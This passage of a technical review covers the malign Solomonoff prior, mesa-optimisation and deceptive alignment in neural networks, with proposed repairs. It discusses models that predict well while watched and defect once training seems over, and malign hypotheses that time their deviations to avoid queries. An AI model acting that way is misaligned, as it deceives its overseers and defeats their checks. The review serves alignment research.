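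In this case, M's log loss is close to zero. M still predicts nearly as well as every computable rule on the sequence that actually occurs, since that inequality holds for any sequence. But the need to predict accurately no longer restrains the consequentialists, because they can choose among self-fulfilling predictions and repeat the manipulation whenever the opportunity arises.

Wentworth also gives AIXI as an example, because its future data depend on its present actions. This isn't quite right, since AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given. If some program computes the probabilities of the percepts from the actions, AIXI's total expected loss on what it observes stays bounded, whatever it does.

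Wentworth concludes that M is malign only in particular environments, and that malign agents cannot take over merely by being among its hypotheses. He goes further, arguing that malign agents matter only in worlds that contain M, which researchers already know M handles badly. Researchers need a better theory of such cases for other reasons, and he expects that a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove the problem without any special effort.

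Christiano doubted this. He thought the same problem would remain if a reflective oracle replaced M. He added that a creature in an entirely computable universe could also be vulnerable if it used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior and then relied on the results. He had the same reservation about Kosoy's theory without bridge rules, because he thought removing them had little to do with the conditions under which M is eventually correct.

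The ship example supports Christiano. The storm doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, and a fixed program generates all the data up to and including step T, so the theorem applies in full. M still fails at the step that matters. Wentworth could answer that a forecast harms only those who act on it, so M affects the world in every harmful case. But that effect can begin with the harm. A theory that only corrected M's predictions about the consequences of its own forecasts would not have saved the ship, because M needed different weights before the crew sailed.

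Wentworth's argument is stronger when it concerns lasting influence. In a computable world that ignores M's forecasts, malign hypotheses eventually use up their lead on the data M observes, so they can cause only a limited number of failures. They can keep steering observed events forever only in a case like the bank, where M's forecasts help cause the events they predict.

Christiano nevertheless thought that the malignness of M was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. In his view, it arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and people have other reasons to avoid that situation. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis far more intelligent than itself makes poor use of computing power that it could have used to reason equally well itself. Kosoy disagreed, because a predictor might infer what such agents would do without running them. Christiano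 granted that this would be less wasteful, but he still thought it a worse way to learn about the world than learning directly what those agents had learned.

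## Whether the argument carries over to limited learners and neural networks

Nobody can run M, so the malign-prior argument matters in practice only if something like it applies to predictors that people can build, which have limited time and memory. The most capable of these are neural networks, which are functions with up to billions of parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network predicts its data well.

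People often conflate two claims about such predictors. One is that simulators in another universe control a program's output, and the other is that a search for good predictors finds a mesa-optimiser with its own goal.

### Simulators and mesa-optimisers

Christiano stated the second claim in *Open question* (2018). Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then relies on it for future predictions. The search may find a daemon, his term for a consequentialist that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. In different circumstances, it may make false predictions that serve its own goals. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem.

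*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for the general case. In the paper's sense, an optimiser searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that is itself an optimiser. A network that chooses chess moves by comparing the positions they lead to might be one, but a network that applies a fixed rule for recognising cats is not.

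On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that "mesa" is a Greek prefix meaning the opposite of "meta". He described outer alignment as the problem of matching the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, to what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the model's own objective, the mesa-objective, to the loss function.

Mesa-optimisation requires only that the available models include optimisers and that training finds one. It is harmless if the mesa-objective leads to good predictions everywhere. If the mesa-objective matches the loss function on the training data but not elsewhere, the model may fail even if it has no information about its training. Christiano's daemon, a case of what researchers call deceptive alignment, has to meet further conditions. It must have a goal beyond its current prediction, recognise that predicting well keeps it in use,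 and be able to tell when it no longer needs to predict well.

| Premise | Simulators | Deceptive mesa-optimiser | Under a limit on computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short program runs a universe in which agents evolve | Required | Not required | Fails if the program runs the universe step by step |
| The agents reproduce the data of a user in another universe | Required | Not required, since the model receives the data directly | Much harder |
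| The search finds a compact program that plans | Not required | Required | Can hold if planning is an efficient way to predict |
| The agent's goal differs from accurate prediction | Required | Required | Can hold |
| The agent can tell when a false prediction would pay | Required | Required | Can hold, at some cost in time |

### Speed priors

M ignores running time, whereas a speed prior penalises it as well as length. In one version,

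weight(p) = 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes),

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

In the invented example, the true hypothesis had 1,000 bits and the simulation hypothesis had 920. Suppose our universe takes 10^120 steps to run, and the simulators' universe, including their simulation of ours, takes 10^150. The penalties are then 399 and 498 bits, which puts the true hypothesis ahead by about 20 bits. To cancel the simulation hypothesis's 80-bit lead, the simulators' program has to take about 10^24 times as long as the true one. That is plausible for a universe that contains a simulation of ours, but nobody has worked out the ratio.

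This penalty is mild. A 5,000-bit weather model that runs for 10^12 steps counts as 5,040 bits, so both programs that run whole universes still have far more weight. A fixed limit of, say, 10^20 steps would exclude both, so Solomonoff's theorem would no longer apply.

Kosoy thinks a fast program might still reason about simulators without running their universe, but Steiner doubts it. If such a program is possible, the danger would come from how it reasons, whether or not any simulators exist.

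A limit on computing time therefore weakens the first claim most. There was reason to hope that it would defeat the second as well, because a deceptive model does work that an honest one can skip, such as checking whether it is still in training. A strong enough penalty on computation might then favour the honest model.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be malign

Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be deceptive. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is its number of gates. Each gate operates once, so the smallest circuit that solves a problem also does the least computing.

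Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that it can. His argument starts from a collection of tasks that each come with a small training set, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". He makes two assumptions:

1. The smallest circuit that performs well enough across the collection contains a learning algorithm, which searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs it.
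2. On at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive model.

He then merges the collection into a single task by choosing at random which of the original tasks to present. The requirement on average performance is unchanged, so the same circuit is still the smallest that meets it. The smallest circuit for the merged task therefore behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The penalty fails because it applies to the whole circuit and does not control which models the inner search selects. The smallest circuit that can do the search might try short programs first and stop at one that fits. It would then tend to select short models, which may be deceptive even if small circuits would otherwise be safe. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" from the outer search to the inner one.

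A commenter pointed out that the formal step is very small. The proof shows that a minimal circuit for one task can be deceptive if and only if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be. It uses no property of deception, so it would work as well for any other behaviour, and it doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. The rest of the argument depends on whether the two assumptions are plausible.

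Another commenter doubted the first of them. People use learning when they don't know the solution, the commenter argued, but the smallest circuit could have the solution built in. Hubinger replied that a table of solutions grows with the number of tasks, whereas a learning algorithm doesn't. If each entry takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, the table is larger once there are more than 1,000 tasks. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, where it's hard to see how any table could beat an ordinary search. The commenter accepted that a table would do worse, but expected good heuristics, rather than a general search for some objective, to do best.

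In one example, saving gates gives an agent power over a circuit's output without any inner search. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person will say after thinking for n steps, where n can be anything up to 100. A correct circuit chains together 100 one-step simulations of the person and adds a selector that reads off the nth. A circuit that has no selector and always reads the last step is smaller. It still predicts correctly in training if the simulated person decides never to change an answer during the extra steps on any input that might be a training input. On other inputs, the person can use the extra steps for something else. The agent in this example is the simulated person, who was part of the task from the start, so the example doesn't show that small circuits for ordinary tasks contain agents.

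*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* rejects part of Hubinger's case and argues that penalizing both length and running time probably works against deception. This could be true for most tasks even if Hubinger's argument is right, because his argument gives a reason to doubt only that a penalty on computation excludes deceptive models in every case. That reason is only as strong as his second assumption, which he bases on the earlier argument about simple programs.

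### Error bounds for limited programs and for networks

The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq tried to find out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds under these limits. His *From SLT to AIT* (2025) considers a learner that receives a series of inputs, predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each, and sees the correct label after each prediction. The inputs can come from any source, in any order. Like the computable replacement for M in the April 2025 exchange, the learner gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length, which still favours simple programs.

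First suppose that there is no limit on running time and that the program generating the labels fits within the fixed length. The usual bound then holds. Next, Bushnaq allows only programs that run within a fixed time and a fixed amount of memory, so that a computer can carry out the whole method. For every program p that remains,

expected total log loss ≤ H + D(p) + C(p).

H is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, D(p) is the extra loss from using p's probabilities instead, and C(p) is the length in bits of the shortest version of p.

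The extra loss D(p) can grow forever. Suppose a 500-bit program loses 0.01 bits per label more than the truth, and a 5,000-bit program loses 0.001. After 10,000 labels, the first gives the better bound, 600 bits above H. After a million labels, the second gives the better bound, 6,000 bits above H. If no program within the limits is perfect, the bound keeps rising, and the learner's predictions need not converge to the truth. The method is useful only for data that some fast program predicts well. Bushnaq observes that much real data seems to be like this, but he doesn't know why.

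Changing the universal machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, as it does for M. The interpreter also uses somewhat more time and memory, so a program that barely fits within the limits on one machine may not fit on another.

Bushnaq's second result replaces programs with neural networks. The learner starts with equal probability density everywhere in some region of parameter space, whose volume is V. Choose any setting of the parameters, and let f be the function that the network computes with it. Let V_ε be the volume of all settings whose log probabilities differ from f's by at most ε bits on every possible input. The description length of f is then

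C(f, ε) = log2(V / V_ε).

The settings in V_ε make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior, and on n labels each gives the data at least 2^(−εn) times the probability that f does. The whole mixture therefore gives the data at least 2^(−C − εn) times the probability that f does. Taking logarithms,

expected total log loss ≤ H + D(f) + εn + C(f, ε).

This is the dominance argument for M with volumes in place of program lengths. A function counts as simple if many parameter settings compute it. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1. If computing f requires 100 of them to be accurate to within 1/256 and the other 900 can take any value, C is 800 bits. If all 1,000 must be that accurate, C is 8,000 bits.

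The bound doesn't assume independent samples, so it covers a classifier that learns from outdoor pictures of animals and then has to classify indoor ones. But this requires the settings in V_ε to agree with f on every input the learner might receive, whereas the usual theory only requires good average performance on the training distribution. This makes V_ε smaller and C larger.

Like Solomonoff's theorem, this bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so the learner can still make a bad error on the first indoor picture. The bound also requires the learner to update on the correct label after every prediction. If a company trains a network and then fixes its parameters, later mistakes no longer change them, and the network can repeat the same mistake on every indoor picture.

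Bushnaq leaves two conjectures open about whether networks and programs give equivalent priors:

- A learner that uses limited programs can predict as well as any given network, at an extra cost of about the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time can simulate a network.
- A learner that uses networks can predict as well as any given limited program, at an extra cost of about the number of bits needed to build a universal machine into the network. He thinks this is false for some architectures. A family of polynomials fits his definition of a network, and he doubts that it behaves much like a programming language.

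The second conjecture might hold for networks that can run programs, such as those that repeatedly take their own output as input. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, and failed. When a program is short, the parameters of the neurons it doesn't need should be free to take any values. A large negative bias can switch off a spare neuron, but the neuron's other parameters must then stay small enough not to switch it back on, so they aren't completely free.

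In an early version of the construction, each bit of program required many bits of parameters, and this factor grew with the width of the network. A multiplying factor matters much more than an added constant. If each program bit required 100 parameter bits, a program 10 bits longer than its rival could have 2^1000 times less weight, instead of about a thousand times less.

A proof of both conjectures would show that networks inherit the prior over limited programs, including any fast programs that plan and deceive, so it wouldn't make networks safe from mesa-optimisers.

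### The objection from singular learning theory

Bushnaq had sketched the project in *Proof idea* in February 2025, claiming that Bayesian learning on suitable networks is a form of Solomonoff induction. A commenter based an objection on singular learning theory, the mathematics of Bayesian learning for models where many parameter settings compute the same function.

The objection starts from the fact that description length affects Solomonoff's bound only through the choice of prior weights. A network's parameters vary continuously, so no single setting has positive prior weight, and the extra loss generally grows with the number of observations n. For well-behaved models with d parameters, the growing part is about (d/2) log2 n. For neural networks, it is about λ log2 n, where λ, the learning coefficient, reflects how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed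 excess loss decreases.

The prior affects only a constant term, which matters less as n grows. If λ is 50, a million observations contribute about 1,000 bits, and each doubling of the data adds another 50. The commenter saw no reason to treat description length as central if it appears only in the constant.

Bushnaq replied that nobody has to put description length into the prior explicitly. A uniform prior over parameters is enough if some parameters can implement a universal machine and the rest can store a program for it. A shorter program leaves more parameters free, so it occupies a larger volume of parameter space. In the continuous case, he expected description length to appear in the part that grows with n, where the learning coefficient usually appears.

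The commenter accepted much of this but pointed out that it gives only an upper bound on the learning coefficient. A network can always compute a function by simulating a machine that runs a program, but it may have an easier way, and the learning coefficient would then be lower than the program's length suggests. Bushnaq agreed that he had overstated the connection, and said he was least confident about the exact relation to the learning coefficient. He had also noted that for networks without a feedback loop, the learning coefficient probably has more to do with circuit size than with program length.

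The objection succeeds against the claim that the two forms of induction are equivalent. It doesn't affect the later error bound, because that bound uses volumes directly and doesn't require the network to simulate anything.

### Goals that suit a network's prior

Christiano thinks that fitting a neural network amounts to using the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture what people believe about the world.

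A wrong prior may do more harm to some agents than to others. Suppose one AI system tries to maximise next month's sales, and another tries to do what its users would approve of after careful thought. The sales system only needs to predict things that someone will soon measure. The other needs answers to questions for which there is little training data, and a wrong prior matters most for those questions. If both systems are neural networks, the one with the simple goal has an advantage, even though nobody intended it.

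He also concludes that a search for good predictors over a broad class of hypotheses can find programs that are themselves learners with their own priors. An intelligent agent could work out a better prior than "draw a random program" before seeing any data, for instance by considering only worlds in which it exists and its choices matter. Suppose that predicting some data directly takes 50,000 bits, while specifying such an agent takes 10,000 bits and predicting the data with the agent's prior takes another 30,000. Using the agent then takes 10,000 fewer bits in total. Many goals would give the agent a reason to predict well for as long as someone is checking.

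This supports the second claim and doesn't depend on other universes. But the agent's reasoning has to fit within the computation the network can perform. Christiano doesn't estimate either of the quantities being compared for any real network. He says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice, though he thinks there is a reasonable chance that it will matter.

### How closely trained networks resemble Solomonoff induction

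The most direct experiments use meta-learning, which means training a system to learn. Researchers choose a source at random, generate a sequence from it, train a network to predict the next symbol, and repeat this for many sources. The average log loss is lowest if the network predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture of the sources would. A perfectly trained network therefore behaves like a Bayesian learner when it reads a new sequence, even though its parameters no longer change.

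Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this to M in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks on the output. As the limits rise, the distribution of the training data approaches the Solomonoff prior. Most random programs print something trivial, so they also drew programs from a simple statistical model, which made non-trivial ones 137 times as common. The trained networks also improved on some other tasks, such as reversing a string.

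Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review this and related work, much of it their own, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). Where researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, trained networks often match it almost perfectly. But on one family of sources, networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols were tested on sequences of 1,024. An older type of network got gradually worse and transformers failed badly, while the exact Bayesian method had no difficulty. Matching the Bayesian forecast on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave outside it.

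The evidence is less direct for large language models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, compressed image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 62% for the image format PNG. This suggests that it had learned to find very general patterns. The comparison doesn't count the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of test data. Genewein and colleagues also cite tests in which language models systematically violated a requirement of Bayesian forecasting, that a forecaster can't expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction.

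Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training approximates the Solomonoff prior. They use the language model to compress a string x, treat the compressed file as a program that prints x, and add up the weights of such programs. The sum can't exceed M(x), and it rises as the model's loss falls. But any compression program gives a lower bound on M(x) in this way, and the proof doesn't show that the bound is close to M(x). They also treat the model's parameters as part of the universal machine, so the program's length doesn't include them, although 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about a trillion bits. Lower bounds on M's values also don't determine its predictions, which are ratios of those values.

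Some theoretical work from 2026 looks for a preference for simplicity in the network itself. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. Picking parameters at random until they fit the data would therefore tend to produce a function that a small network could compute. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest parameters overall, which common training penalties encourage, already strongly favors algorithmic simplicity.

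Sceptics question what any such resemblance explains. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so it prefers what is simple by that measure. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that minimising log loss doesn't introduce a mixture over programs. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers supplied the programs through the training data, which implies that a language model's prior depends heavily on its training text.

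Even a predictor that approximates the mixture very closely could fail badly in some environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives an example that involves no agents. A deterministic environment begins with a sequence to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−30). The predictor copies the mixture everywhere, except that after this opening it gives both symbols equal probability for the next 10 million steps. On data from the mixture, its expected log loss is higher than the mixture's by less than a hundredth of a bit, because the opening almost never occurs. In the deterministic environment the opening always occurs, so the predictor guesses at random 10 million times, a failure that an average over typical data would not reveal. The example shows that such an approximation exists but leaves open whether training would produce one.

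### Training is a local search

Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, is local search rather than Bayesian updating. It keeps one setting of the parameters and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss on a batch of examples. A Bayesian learner keeps a weight on every possible setting and updates all the weights after each observation.

Bushnaq describes gradient descent as a low-compute approximation to Bayesian learning, biased towards simple functions because more parameter settings compute them. He also mentions that gradient descent fails to learn parity. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the label is 1 if some unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner almost certainly finds the right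 subset within 120 examples. But a subset that is wrong by a single bit predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so a local search gets almost no indication that it is close.

The malign-prior argument compares the total weight of malign hypotheses with that of the others, which does little to show what network training will produce. Gradient descent might never reach a deceptive parameter setting even if such settings fill most of the volume that fits the data, and it could reach one even if they fill very little, depending on its path from the starting point. An argument that training produces deceptive networks therefore has to describe that path and explain why an early, incompetent version of the agent would already have reduced the loss. Training also produces only one network, so no other hypotheses can outweigh its prediction when it fails.

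Deceptive alignment also requires a model to recognise when it is being tested. Genewein and colleagues measured a much simpler ability, noticing that the source of the data has changed. They trained networks to predict tosses of a coin whose bias changed at hidden times. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss came within about a hundredth of a nat (roughly 0.014 bits) of the best possible method's, and their forecasts adjusted quickly after each change. A network with fixed parameters can therefore infer from its input which situation it is in. Telling a safety test from ordinary use is far harder than detecting a change in a coin's bias. Every accurate predictor of such data needs this ability, whether or not it is honest, so the result does not show how much weight a network's prior puts on models that would use the ability to deceive.

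## Proposed repairs and what each assumes

No record of accurate predictions rules out a malign hypothesis. Researchers have therefore tried to change when a predictor acts, which prior it uses, whether it treats itself as part of the world, or how it makes decisions.

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, worked through early versions of several of these ideas in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, and her objections are a useful test for the later versions. She allows that a "naturalised" predictor, one that treats itself as part of the world, might remove the simulators' advantage, but objects that alien civilisations could also build naturalised predictors and feed them our sensor's record. If they built enough of them, most predictors with that record would belong to aliens, and a predictor that reasoned well about which one it was would expect its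 next observation to be whatever the aliens had chosen to show it.

Excluding simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos. These zoos work like Dai's trillion copies. Another repair would give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but this requires knowing which parts of the universe matter before doing any induction. If that judgement is wrong, the aliens can give their zoo planets access to an overrated region. Taylor also doubted that a speed prior would be enough, since a short, fast program might reason about zoos without simulating one.

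### Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, leave the prior alone and change when the system acts on it. Their system tries to behave as a human demonstrator would, and asks the demonstrator when it is unsure. It works as follows:

1. The system starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose.
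2. It ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designer sets α, which is a small number.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

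Suppose the system keeps two hypotheses. One gives the actions "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The system then goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1.

In the storm example, a malign hypothesis had about a billion times the weight of the true one, and the two disagreed only on the day the ship was due to sail. Suppose they now predict what an experienced captain would do. If α is a billionth or less, the system keeps both. On the day of the storm, the malign hypothesis predicts that the captain would sail and the true one predicts that the captain would stay in port, so the system queries the captain. The captain stays in port, so the malign hypothesis loses its weight and no ship is lost.

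The paper's bound on the number of questions is

E[ q_1³ + q_2³ + q_3³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Here q_t is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of available actions, and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The bound allows infinitely many questions, but they have to become rarer. A system that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

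A second theorem shows that the true hypothesis always stays among the kept ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, the system has at most a 0.1% chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis. But s then grows with the fourth power of 1/w, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

As long as the system keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Once we include the times it asks, its total probability of any action is at most 1 + q_t times the demonstrator's. The main theorem follows from this. Suppose an event would have probability b in the first t steps if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis always among the kept ones, is at most

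t² s / [ ln(t² s / 27b) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3 b^(1/3))) ]³.

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, b is zero and so is the imitator's probability of causing it. For any other event, the bound is extremely weak. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a true hypothesis that starts with half the weight, and α = 1/200, the theorem guarantees a probability below 1% only for events with b below about 10^(−199,000).

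In the paper's toy example, the method performs much better than its bounds guarantee. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The system considers 531,441 hypotheses about the employee's habits, with α = 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, about 4% of the restaurant requests, and no client quit. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of questions until after about s steps. However, the example includes no deceptive hypotheses, so it does not test the method against them.

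Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as it does for a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They assume that the true demonstrator is on the list, that α is chosen well, and that the environment reacts the same way whether the human or the machine chose the action. They concede that the first of these is often unrealistic, and they have no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs to set α.

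The system also avoids the exploration that destroys asymptotically optimal agents, because it tries only what it expects the demonstrator to do. It is therefore about as safe around traps as the demonstrator, if the demonstrator can answer in time. It isn't designed to outperform the demonstrator at anything. Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the opposing arguments they answer concern a subroutine inside the learner.

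### How many questions the system has to ask

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano objected mainly to the number of questions required. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On one decision, all 999 false hypotheses favor the same disastrous action. On each of the others, 998 false hypotheses agree with the true one, and the remaining false one predicts that the right action would be disastrous. The split is 999 to 1 every time, so every decision requires a question. In this case the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

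Kosoy sketched a better count for a simple case in which every hypothesis is deterministic and each prediction is 0 or 1. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least a known δ and that the malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most a known ε. The system predicts a value if the hypotheses that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, because removing every malign hypothesis could not then reverse the result. It also predicts whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks.

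When the system asks a question, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the answer removes about half of the total. After about log2(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is close to ε. Each further question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so there can be at most about ε/δ further questions. With ε = 2^(−10) and δ = 2^(−40), the system asks about 10 questions in the first stage and up to about a billion in the second.

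Christiano accepted this calculation but doubted that ε/δ is small enough. If there are a billion competent malign hypotheses and users will answer only a billion questions, the hypotheses could use up all the questions. A billion is about 2^30, so the true hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones. He thought the difference might well be 100 bits. If each hypothesis takes a trillion bits, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he would be surprised if the lengths matched even that closely. The 80-bit lead in the invented ledger is also far above the 30-bit limit.

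Cohen replied that one question is enough to refute a single malign hypothesis, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2^100 malign programs shorter than the true one, because adding bits to the first produces others. Cohen accepted the count. But many of those programs would differ only in bits that have no effect, so they would deviate on the same date and one question would refute them all. The number of questions needed depends on the number of different dates on which the malign hypotheses deviate.

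Cohen expected the malign hypotheses to deviate on the same few dates. If they spread out, the first to deviate would exhaust the users' patience, which would help those that waited but gain the first ones nothing. Christiano thought that a competent malign hypothesis wouldn't deviate on a date when it expected the system to ask. Another participant suggested that malign hypotheses with partly similar goals might sacrifice themselves for one another, but Cohen doubted that their goals would be similar enough. He also cared about the proportion of steps on which the system asks, rather than the total number of questions. None of them had a model of how the hypotheses would choose their dates, and without one it is hard to say how many questions a real system would need.

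Cohen's best guess was that the extra work of deceiving makes malign hypotheses longer than the true one. If so, an easier repair is to use the shortest hypothesis. Christiano replied that part of a program can have a longer description than the whole. A short program can generate and run a longer one, and a malign program might contain the true model of the demonstrator in this way.

Asking may also be unsafe. Kosoy assumed it never does harm, but said people should question this. If every careful AI system stopped to ask at the same moment, the systems that weren't careful would carry on. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise the rest.

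Neural networks present a further difficulty because training normally produces only one network, with nothing to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. A critic replied that networks trained by the same method tend to behave very similarly, so their agreement might mean little.

Kosoy then proposed teaching one network when to ask, using artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. Asking would earn a reward of 0. With one choice of settings, a perfect forecast would earn 0.1, and a forecast that gave some outcome ten times its true probability would earn about −8. The critic objected that the trained network might not pursue this reward, and that a deceptive network could wait for a sign that training was over, such as news that someone had factored a number too large for present-day computers. Kosoy answered that the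 network couldn't tell training from use if both drew their environments from the same prior. This answer again assumes realisability. The critic also doubted that such a network could compete with networks that learn from real data.

### Changing the prior

Kosoy had first thought that a large ε/δ would mean that we really are in a simulation. During the discussion she changed her mind, accepting that a simulation hypothesis can save many bits on its bridge rule without being true. She then sketched a prior meant to remove the saving. To draw a hypothesis from it:

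1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior. This program supplies the physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that makes very large numbers likely.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with n states. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of its states it is in.
4. Run the program's output through the automaton. The result is the hypothesis's prediction.

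The automaton is the bridge rule. Under M, shorter bridge rules get more weight, but here a bridge rule can be long and arbitrary as long as it is easy to run. For example, if the probability of having n states is proportional to n^(−1.01), the automaton has more than a million states about 87% of the time. Every hypothesis gets a large bridge rule even if it doesn't need one, so simulators gain little from having a short one. Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would end up with similar beliefs. In her story about the summoned being, the being and the milkmaid would then agree about whether they were in a simulation.

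The new prior differs from M by at most a constant factor, so Solomonoff's theorem still holds for it. As Kosoy pointed out, the malign-prior problem also comes from a constant factor.

Christiano worried that a very short program could run every possible computation and the automaton could then pick out one of them without any complexity penalty. Kosoy answered that there would be a penalty. Selecting a program of n bits takes an automaton with about n specific states, and the probability that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m^(−n). If m is a million, each bit moved from the program to the automaton carries a penalty of about 20 bits instead of one. But the same calculation seems to apply to the true bridge rule. If only one particular automaton can find our sensor, that automaton is also very improbable, so the proposal appears to need a great many automata that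 can find it.

Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed more broadly about whether anyone can write down a good enough prior. Christiano feared that simulators would exploit any remaining gap. He preferred a predictor that reasons as well as they do, so that it notices any improvement to its prior that they notice. Kosoy thought that most gaps would be harmless. A prior that mistakenly favours a certain kind of universe also favours simulators who evolved in that kind of universe. These simulators would tend to share the mistake and look for victims in the same kind of universe, which makes them less competitive with the true hypothesis for our universe.

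Another possible repair is to choose the universal machine at random, to protect users from simulators who look for convenient machines, as in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose one machine in 1,024 describes the simulators' universe in 300 bits and the others need 350. A user who picks one of these machines at random has only a 0.1% chance of picking the convenient one, but the other machines may suit other simulators. A user who averages over all 1,024 machines gives the universe a weight of about 2^(−310), which leaves the simulators with 40 of the 50 bits they gained from the convenient machine.

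Randomising doesn't affect any advantage that simulators have on every machine in the set. If none of the machines has a short code for "the sensor of a predictor", the true hypothesis needs the same long bridge rule on all of them. Neither randomising nor Kosoy's prior deals with Taylor's zoos. A zoo planet can have the same physics and the same sensors as the original, so a change that makes the real sensor easier to find does the same for its copies.

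### Treating the predictor as part of the world

To address the bridge-rule problem more directly, one commenter on Taylor's post proposed letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using almost no bits. The true hypothesis could then include the instruction "find the place where this code is running". If that instruction took 50 bits instead of the 400 in the ledger, the true hypothesis would take 650 bits and the simulation 920. But simulators and the owners of a zoo can run the same code, so the predictor would still have to work out which copy it is.

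Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) removes the need for a bridge rule that points to the agent's sensor. A hypothesis describes a universe from the outside, including which computations take place in it. The agent looks for universes that run its own program with the observations it has had, and its goals also concern which computations take place. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe the parts of the world that the agent has enough computing power to model and leave the rest open. One drawback is that such an agent can't prefer that some computation not take place.

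If we remove every entry for a channel or sensor from the invented ledger, the true hypothesis has 500 bits and the simulation hypothesis has 770. This comparison is only a rough guide to a theory that works differently from M, but it shows why Kosoy expects the simulators' main advantage to disappear.

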